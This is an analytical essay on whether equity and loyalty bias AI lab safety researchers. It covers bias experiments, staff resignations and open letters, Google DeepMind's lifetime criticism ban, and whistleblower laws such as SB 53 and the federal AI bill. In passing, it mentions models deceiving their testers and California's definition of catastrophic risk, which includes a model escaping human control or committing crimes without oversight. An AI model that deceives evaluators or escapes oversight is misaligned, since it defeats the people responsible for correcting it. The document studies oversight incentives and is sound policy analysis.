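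### Bias in sincere judgement

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own slanted advice by offering them money to correct it. The 112 participants negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. The agents first gave advice in public. Each agent then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was paid an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

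The sellers' agents privately valued the company at an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both had read the same information. Even agents who had knowingly exaggerated in public had every reason to be accurate in private. Both groups knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. The sellers' agents guessed that it had raised theirs by $0.89 million and the buyers' agents that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which adds up to about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

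The experiment by Moore and colleagues is good evidence that working for one side biases sincere judgement, but much weaker evidence that owning a stake does. They paid some agents a fixed $9, tied others' pay to the sale price, and let clients decide afterwards how much extra to give the rest. The agents' private valuations didn't differ significantly between these pay schemes, and people with no financial interest in the price were also biased.

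The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay because it had only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay scheme. Pay may also have made no difference because the stakes were tiny. When pay depended on the price, an extra $1 million on the sale earned the seller's agent 50 cents.

Moore and colleagues suggest a third explanation. An agent who exaggerates for money can tell herself she did it for the pay and keep her private opinion. If she exaggerates out of loyalty, she doesn't have that excuse, and the easiest way to feel consistent is to believe what she said. No experiment has tested whether equity biases judgement more than a cash bonus does, but on this account it might, because companies grant equity partly to make staff feel like owners.

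In another experiment with fixed pay, Moore and colleagues varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting first. Sellers' agents again gave higher valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness to the client made no significant difference to the gap. The agents could also bet on their private valuations, and 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

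These participants were mostly young people recruited around two universities. Moore and colleagues also tested professionals, giving five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, and more experienced auditors did no better.

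An eight-point difference is modest, but a line in a questionnaire was enough to produce it. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

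Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their realising how much. This could happen to a safety researcher over several years, as she accepts one slightly weaker test after another. She would probably be at some risk even if she were paid only a salary, because she works for the lab, likes her colleagues and wants the company to succeed.

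### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Exposing accounting fraud nearly always lowers the share price, because the price is based on false figures, but a safety warning may not lower it. Investors might ignore a researcher's claim that future models could be catastrophic, or even take a warning about a model's abilities as a sign that the model will sell well. In those cases, a shareholder loses little by speaking. The accounting studies are a better guide to warnings that would lead to a delay, a recall or new regulation, since those cost the company money.

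An employee who hides a fraud may only postpone her loss, because fraud tends to come out eventually. But staying silent about a dangerous model could protect her wealth permanently if the model harms people without hurting the company, or if the harm comes after she has sold her stock.

Long-term owners may want dangers fixed because an accident could ruin the company, and the willingness to report among people with valuable options about to vest gives this some support. But stock gives them this incentive only to the extent that the company would pay for the harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the lab's value, and fixing the model would delay the launch and lower the share price by 3%. A researcher with $10 million of stock expects to lose $100,000 if the lab launches and $300,000 if it waits. As an owner, she should prefer to launch unless the chance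 of the accident is above 3%.

An employee who considers an accident only as an owner would not count the deaths it caused, even if it killed a thousand people. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to prevent accidents that are quite likely to ruin the company, but a much weaker one to prevent unlikely accidents that would mostly harm other people. It also gives them more reason to report a fault to a manager, who may fix it quietly, than to the public.

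A researcher who expects AI to cause a catastrophe would be indifferent to her stock only if she were close to certain of it. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone before she can spend the money. Her $14.2 million of unvested stock is then worth as much to her as $10.7 million would be to someone who expects no catastrophe, which is still a very strong reason to keep her job. Even at 90%, it would be worth $1.4 million. She may also doubt that one warning would change the odds much, but she would almost certainly lose the stock if she resigned.

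Jacob Coxon's resignation before his stock vested shows that some people with these fears do give up the money. But owning stock could also bias people's judgement of whether to expect catastrophe. People who think AI is likely to go well are more likely to join a lab and accept its stock, much as Oyer and Schaefer argued that options attract employees who believe in their company. A safety team's optimism is therefore not evidence that equity caused it.

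Lab employees also hold much more valuable equity than employees at the companies in the accounting studies. Anthropic's employees held options over roughly 10% of the company at the listing, compared with 6.14% for rank-and-file staff at the misreporting companies without a whistleblower. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure may include senior people, but the amounts per person are certainly far larger than any in the studies.

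The findings on biased judgement probably apply to AI safety better than those on knowing silence. In the auditors' cases, accounting rules gave no clear answer, and safety researchers constantly face the same situation. For example, there is no agreed standard for how often a model may deceive its testers before a lab should delay its release. A researcher who leans towards her employer can find a respectable argument for launching, and may never come to believe she has something to report.

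In these studies, the closest equivalent of a safety team is a company's accounting staff, whose job includes catching errors that their bosses might prefer to leave alone. *Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray, 2023) describes research on the pay of lower-level accountants at 384 listed US companies between 2000 and 2004. Financial reports were better at companies that paid these accountants more in total, but worse at companies that relied more on bonuses and equity to pay them. Both patterns were stronger where senior executives had more to gain from misreporting.

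These are correlations, and a company that cares about honest accounts may also choose to pay its accountants well and mostly in salary. Christopher Armstrong, one of the researchers, thought junior accountants were unlikely to initiate misreporting, but found it easier to believe that they would ignore it. He also warned that executives who set these employees' pay could design it to encourage complicity, and he wanted company boards to oversee their pay.

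## What lab staff with equity have said and done

Since 2024, a fair number of lab employees have resigned publicly, signed open letters or criticised their employer while still working there. These are the main named cases, in date order.

| Who and when | Role | Employed at the time? | Equity | What they said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Researcher, OpenAI | Leaving | Refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose 85% of his family's wealth, but kept it | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly |
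| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led a safety team, OpenAI | Leaving | Unknown | OpenAI was neglecting safety |
| "Right to Warn" signatories, June 2024 | Eleven from OpenAI, two from DeepMind | Five were, eight had left | Jacob Hilton still had a stake in OpenAI, others mostly unknown | Labs should let staff voice concerns |
| Twelve former staff, April 2025 | Various, OpenAI | No | Unknown | OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission |
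| Tom Cunningham, September 2025 | Economic researcher, OpenAI | Leaving | Unknown | OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research critical of AI |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | Leaving | Unknown | The world is in peril, and values often give way to pressure |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher, OpenAI | Leaving | Unknown | Objected to advertising |
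| Alex Turner, 2026 | Research scientist, DeepMind | Yes, then left | Unknown | Google should refuse military work without limits |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Leaving | Gave up his whole Anthropic grant, kept OpenAI equity | The labs are gambling with people's lives |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Yes | Unknown | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
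| Julie Steele, September 2026 | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Yes | Unknown | AI companies need to slow down |
| Joe Benton and Josh Engels, September 2026 | Researchers, Anthropic and DeepMind | Leaving | Unknown | Raised concerns about increasingly capable systems |
| Andreas Kirsch, September and October 2026 | Senior research scientist, DeepMind | Yes, then left | Unknown | AI may kill everyone, and Google forbids criticism for life |
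| Sofia Liguori, October 2026 | Research engineer, DeepMind | No | Unknown | Objected to Google's military work |
| Shaya Zarkesh, December 2026 | Researcher, Anthropic | No | Unknown | Anthropic is too distrustful of its rivals |

Equity is entirely unknown in twelve of the fifteen rows. We know about Kokotajlo's and Coxon's because giving up money was part of their story and made their warnings more believable. Someone who resigns after vesting everything has no similar reason to publish the amount. The known cases therefore probably over-represent leavers who gave up money.

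### What the people who left said

Mrinank Sharma's length of service at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much of his equity had vested by his last day, 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma (2026) wrote that he had arrived in San Francisco two years earlier, while Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* says he had worked at Anthropic since 2023. On the usual four-year schedule, between half and three-quarters of his first grant would have vested. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between his departure and the listing, so any unvested stock he gave up would have become much more valuable.

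Sharma's resignation letter doesn't mention equity. It describes constant pressure at Anthropic to set aside what matters most, but gives no example. In a footnote, he says he wrote about this in more detail in two internal documents, which he would like to share but can't because of confidentiality agreements. Those agreements would have applied even if he had sold all his shares.

Zoë Hitzig explained her departure from OpenAI in an essay that criticised its move into advertising, Global News reports. If OpenAI had followed her advice, it would have given up a source of revenue, which would probably have lowered the value of any equity she had kept. Tom Cunningham complained about OpenAI's research in an internal message, according to The American Bazaar, so the public heard of it only because the message reached the press.

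International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Joe Benton and Josh Engels left for independent safety research. Unvested equity should discourage this sort of move most. Some people make it anyway, but we don't know how much equity either of them had left to vest, so we can't say how hard leaving was.

Shaya Zarkesh came to see bias in his own judgement after leaving Anthropic in about September 2026. He published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. IT Home's *Anthropic 离职研究员* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's account, says he left partly because he was no longer sure Anthropic's existence made the world better. Talking to hundreds of people in AI and the media afterwards made him more confident that he had been right to leave. He had called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there,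 but hadn't realised that its distrust of other labs might be turning important partners into enemies. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman.

Zarkesh describes a bias that he fully recognised only after leaving. He argues that Anthropic justifies building ever more capable models by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead, and that this gives the whole company an incentive to think badly of its competitors. He doesn't blame his equity in this account, and an employee paid only in cash would hear the same argument. Stock could strengthen the bias, since a shareholder gains if Anthropic leads, but readers can't distinguish that effect from ordinary loyalty in his letter. He also praised the company's research, its work on regulation and Dario Amodei's care for employees, which makes it less likely that he wrote simply out of resentment.

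### Speaking while still employed

In June 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, while at least five of the seven former employees signed by name, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's 'serious risks'*. Neel Nanda signed by name while employed at DeepMind. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, but its employees may not yet have trusted that promise. They could also have lost their jobs and unvested units, which the promise didn't cover.

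By September 2026, current staff at all three labs were speaking out under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch did so in the week that Coxon resigned, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", which suggests that many colleagues already shared his fears and discussed them in private.

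Saying that AI is dangerous may not have been very risky for them, however. Altman told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so Hubinger hardly contradicted his chief executive by putting the chance of human extinction at over 10%. Accusing Anthropic of hiding a particular fault, or calling for it to stop regardless of what its rivals did, would have been a harder test of his independence.

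Some researchers can also be bold because their employers can't easily replace them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and favourable vesting schedules. With a buyout from a rival, such a researcher could threaten to leave without risking much. The people with the most equity on paper may therefore be among the least constrained by it. A safety researcher with less bargaining power could have much less equity but be more afraid of losing it.

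Employees have had some success with this leverage. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions came mainly from what it was seeing in its own technology. Public anger about AI was also growing at the time, so OpenAI might have changed course without pressure from staff.

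In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), Alex Turner describes trying to use other people's leverage to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were hard to replace were ready to leave. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any such deal. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon but, as far as Turner could tell, didn't use his position to block Google's deal. Turner left after Google signed it.

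Turner warns that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations, and Dean may have done more than Turner saw. But if the account is right, fear of losing unvested stock is unlikely to explain why Dean didn't do more, because he was Google's thirtieth employee and presumably has enough money never to work again.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. According to Wiblin, they say that OpenAI gave each of them a different, weak reason in simultaneous meetings. The company later referred to a larger breach of trust without saying exactly what it was, and Wall Street Journal reporting suggests that the firings began with a leak investigation. It isn't clear whether the researchers' views played a part. Either way, their colleagues might become more cautious,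 because the firings showed that OpenAI was prepared to dismiss safety staff.

### Open letters and organised groups

Large numbers of staff have signed letters about AI, but the risk they took depends on what their employer thought of the letter.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, called for a collective slowdown in AI development. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports over 1,200 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, while Curi reports more than 1,000. The counts may differ only because they were taken at different times.

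Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so it's weak evidence that their staff will defy them. Anyone who signed before the endorsement took more risk than those who signed after. A collective slowdown is also easier for a shareholder to accept than a unilateral one, because her company doesn't fall behind its rivals. It might even protect the leading labs from new competitors. The letter does show that owning equity doesn't stop hundreds of people from saying publicly that their industry is moving too fast, but we can't infer from it how many would sign a letter asking their own employer to stop while the others carried on.

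The letters about military work are a better test, because the signatories opposed business that their employers wanted. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic. Google was then negotiating with the Pentagon, and OpenAI had just announced its own deal. More than 600 Google employees later signed an open letter against Google's deal, according to Fortune (2026). But many of the signatories worked at Google, where vested stock is easy to sell, and the totals don't separate safety staff from other employees.

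The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the group two days after Coxon resigned, and encouraged people who were staying to ask how they could use their leverage. Collective action could reduce the threat of forfeiture, because a lab can dismiss one researcher much more easily than a hundred. But the group had only just gone public when The Irish Times reported on it, so there is evidence that some staff want to organise, but not yet that organising works.

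Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published filmed interviews at frominside.ai with twelve people who work or used to work at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Irving went further than the July letter when he told Reuters that labs exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since each could stop on its own.

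Nanda, who currently works at DeepMind, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. In a discussion of whether the warnings are marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her remark is unusually frank, but we can't tell from it whether the pay has changed her views.

Palisade acknowledges that it found people mainly through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety team members are over-represented. When SMARTmania wrote about the interviews, Palisade had recorded 22 and published 12. The one person from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company. With so few people chosen in this way, chance or Palisade's contacts could easily explain the absence of current Anthropic staff, so it doesn't show that the company's coming listing kept them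 away.

### The lifetime ban on criticism at Google DeepMind

In autumn 2026, some DeepMind researchers in London discovered that their contracts forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. OpenAI's old exit agreement contained much the same promise, but it also put at risk the equity a person had already earned. DeepMind's parent company has been listed on the stock market for over two decades, so once staff own their shares, they can sell them without waiting for a tender offer or asking Google's permission.

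The dispute became public on 21 October, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Sofia Liguori told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, who had also just quit over military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised it formally in September and nothing had changed. Other UK staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause.

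Dozens of employees discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that two current employees spoke to the Washington Post anonymously because they feared action from the company. One doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought it was meant to intimidate people.

A contract can frighten staff even when the company has no control over their vested stock. Wilkins (2026) points out in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many Google staff had accepted theirs as a condition of employment. Google therefore didn't need to offer them anything when they left. Liguori said that people were scared of retaliation and of putting their careers at risk, fears that a researcher with no shares could also have.

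The DeepMind clause was probably easier to defy than OpenAI's agreement. To punish a former employee, Google would have had to take legal action and accept the publicity, while OpenAI could have threatened to cancel her units or exclude her from a share sale. Liguori and Kirsch spoke out before Google had said it wouldn't enforce the clause.

This comparison removes only the company's control over vested equity. Current DeepMind staff still have unvested stock to lose, which may be one reason the two who talked to the Post wanted to stay anonymous. They could also lose money if Google's share price fell, although a warning about one AI model should affect Google less than Anthropic or OpenAI because Google has a huge advertising business.

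On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had removed the ban on criticism after employment from its terms for new hires. Existing contracts stayed the same, and employees want Google to change those too.

### What silence can't tell us

It's hard to estimate the effect of equity from these cases because we see only the people who speak. The number of speakers is

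S = N × w × s

The number of staff who speak out depends on how many have a serious concern and what share of those people make it public. If ten people speak out at a lab with 500 safety staff, it could be that 2% of the staff have a serious concern and all of them make it public, or that 40% have one and only one in twenty of them does. In the second case, 190 people have serious concerns and do not make them public.

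Equity could lower s by making people afraid to speak, or w by biasing their judgement. It could still matter even though more people are speaking out. The sudden increase in September 2026 followed the July hacking incident and Coxon's resignation, which probably raised both w and s regardless of what people's stock was worth.

People also keep quiet for many reasons other than money. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long been scared of seeming too alarmist. Sharma cites confidentiality, and Nanda stays because he thinks he can reduce the risks from inside. These reasons are believable, but someone who stays partly for the money might give the same ones and sincerely believe them.

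People without lab equity also stay quiet. During the Pentagon dispute, Turner asked Stuart Russell, an academic who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, for a public statement. Russell agreed to seek one from the association he chairs and promised to poll its members. According to Turner, neither the poll nor the statement appeared. If someone whose career doesn't depend on a lab can hesitate like this, we shouldn't assume equity explains an employee's hesitation.

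Even if every employee published their holdings, the totals could overstate how much money they have received or plan to keep. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one lab employee who would look very rich on paper describes a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. They expected to donate most of the rest and had not yet had a chance to sell any.

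An anonymous staff survey could avoid some of these problems, but the available figures don't cover equity. Fortune reports that in a vote of union members at DeepMind, 98% backed a bid for union recognition as part of a campaign against military contracts. These voters had already chosen to join a union, so the result can't be taken as the opinion of DeepMind's whole staff.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed far more people in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to SMARTmania, the 1,489 respondents put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and an average of 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted replied.

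Hubinger and Nanda, who both work at labs, give figures at or above that median, which is some evidence that lab equity doesn't make everyone who holds it complacent. But they may not be typical of lab staff, because they are safety researchers who chose to speak publicly and are probably among the most worried people at their companies. A more useful survey would ask a random sample of lab staff whether they had ever held back a concern and why, and compare their answers with how much unvested stock they had.

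## What the law protects when staff report concerns

Most US employers can fire a worker for any reason or none. The First Amendment doesn't stop them from firing her for what she says, because it restrains only the government. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but each protects only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. The main ones are described below as they stood in December 2026.

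| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Fines on the company, nothing for the employee |
| Dodd-Frank Act, in force | Staff of listed and private companies | Securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in force | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud and securities violations | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Whatever makes the employee whole |
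| California SB 53, in force | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, breaches of the state's AI safety rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, responsible people at the company | Court orders, legal fees |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5, in force | All employees | Violations of any law | Government agencies, supervisors | Damages |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former staff and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, neglected dangers | Agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
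| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Full compensation under national law |

None of these laws lists unvested equity among its remedies, so whether a researcher recovers her stock depends on how a court interprets phrases such as "back pay", which lawmakers wrote with salaries in mind.

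### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Under Rule 21F-17, no one may impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award, even though the agreements allowed them to file reports.

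OpenAI's exit papers contained a similar waiver. In a July 2024 letter that The Washington Post made public, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff waive awards, required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports.

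Given the Monolith case, the complaint looks strong on the waiver of awards, but the SEC doesn't seem to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the agreements. The rule would have been little help to the former employees even if it had. It covers communication with the SEC, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from enforcing a promise not to criticise the company in a newspaper, and any fine would have gone to the government. Monolith's fine equals about two weeks' vesting for the researcher in the earlier example who joined Anthropic in March 2025.

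### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's staff could use the Dodd-Frank Act even before the company listed. This 2010 financial law protects people who report securities violations to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act doesn't protect someone from retaliation if she has reported only to her manager. A safety researcher usually tells her manager first, so she could lose her job before she qualified for protection.

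The listing made the company subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The act also protects internal reports, and it lets an employee refuse private arbitration of her claim, whatever her contract says. She must file the claim with the Labor Department within 180 days. The act doesn't generally cover OpenAI's staff, because OpenAI is still private. It covers DeepMind's US staff because it extends to subsidiaries of listed companies.

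The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress named subsidiaries in the law only after these dismissals.

Both acts are about investors, and a dangerous model isn't a fraud on investors. But a listed company makes many public statements about its risks. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders that it had tested a model thoroughly, and a researcher knew it had skipped the tests. If the difference would matter to investors, she could report a securities violation. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is honestly describing a reckless plan has nothing to report under either act.

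### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, covers only some staff at frontier labs. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most safety researchers should qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, also criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and making labs tell staff their rights.

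A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real oversight, or escaping control. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this threshold as too high.

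The law also protects reports that a lab has broken the state's transparency rules, however small the danger. Those rules require a large lab to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab skips a test it committed to in its framework, a researcher can report the breach without showing that anyone might die. This may be the more useful protection for safety staff, although a lab can weaken it by committing to less in its framework.

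SB 53 doesn't mention back pay, but it lets courts award legal fees and issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. An employee can ask for an injunction as soon as she files her claim, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. This could be worth more to her than damages, because if the court ordered the lab to keep her employed during the case, her stock would presumably keep vesting. No court seems to have ordered this yet, and judges are often reluctant to force an employer to keep someone it no longer trusts.

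She can add a claim under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who reports a violation of any law and lets her sue for damages. SB 53 states that its remedies add to those in other laws. (It also states that the "loss of value of equity" is not damage to property, but that concerns what counts as a catastrophe. A crash in a lab's share price isn't one.)

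### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect any current or former employee or contractor, including those who, like Coxon, don't work on safety. Its sponsors had exit agreements like OpenAI's in mind. Senator Chris Coons (2025) complained that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements deterred staff from going to the federal government.

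Under the bill, an employee could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to the public. The last category covers conduct that breaks no law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond, because a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A lab could argue that holding a few meetings about the danger counted as a response.

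The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". If OpenAI excluded a former employee with private stock from a share sale because she had testified to Congress, she could argue that this was retaliation. No existing US law addresses a company's control over vested equity so directly, though the bill doesn't mention stock and a court might read "post-employment" more narrowly.

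The bill wasn't law by early December 2026. In June, Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will lapse and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That won't necessarily hurt the bill, because it has sponsors from both parties.

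### Whether Congress would override state protections

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't mention state law, so it would add to California's protections. Broader federal proposals could weaken them.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the office of one of the draft's authors said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized". The draft's authors have split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, a Senate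 draft from Marsha Blackburn would override state laws only where they conflict with it.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would require labs to protect whistleblowers and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said states could still make whistleblower laws, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

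SB 53 protects staff who report that a lab has broken California's transparency rules, but Wiblin notes that Anthropic's draft would bar states from requiring labs to publish their safety plans. If California lost those rules, the whistleblower chapter could remain in force but cover much less. A researcher would then have to show a catastrophic danger or rely on whatever the federal law offered instead. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force under any of these proposals because it applies to every employer.

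### Europe and the UK

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, former employees, contractors and shareholders. If someone shows she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove it acted for another reason. The directive requires full compensation, including for financial loss. That could include lost equity, but national courts will decide how much.

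The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious failure to deal with a known danger may itself be illegal. The directive allows staff to go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But EU countries apply the directive through their own employment laws, so a researcher fired in San Francisco probably can't use it to challenge her dismissal. She can still send a tip to the EU's AI Office, which opened an anonymous channel in 2025.

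DeepMind's London staff come under UK law, which protects reports of a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the conduct reported is legal. A report to the press can also qualify under stricter conditions, such as that the employee had already told the employer and that going public was reasonable. UK law also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report, so Google's lifetime ban on criticism could never have lawfully covered such reports, though it seemed to.

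### A researcher dismissed in month 10

A hypothetical researcher has a stock grant worth $4.8 million that vests at $100,000 a month. She reports her lab to a regulator, and the lab dismisses her ten months into the grant. She keeps $1 million of stock and forfeits $3.8 million if the grant has a six-month cliff, but forfeits all of it if the cliff is one year.

A dismissed employee would first have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. Under SB 53, the lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard is demanding, but labs seldom give whistleblowing as the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and they argue that almost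 nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

A company and the staff it fires may also give different reasons for the dismissal, as happened after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Tomek Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator he was assigned to deal with, and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said that all three mishandled sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

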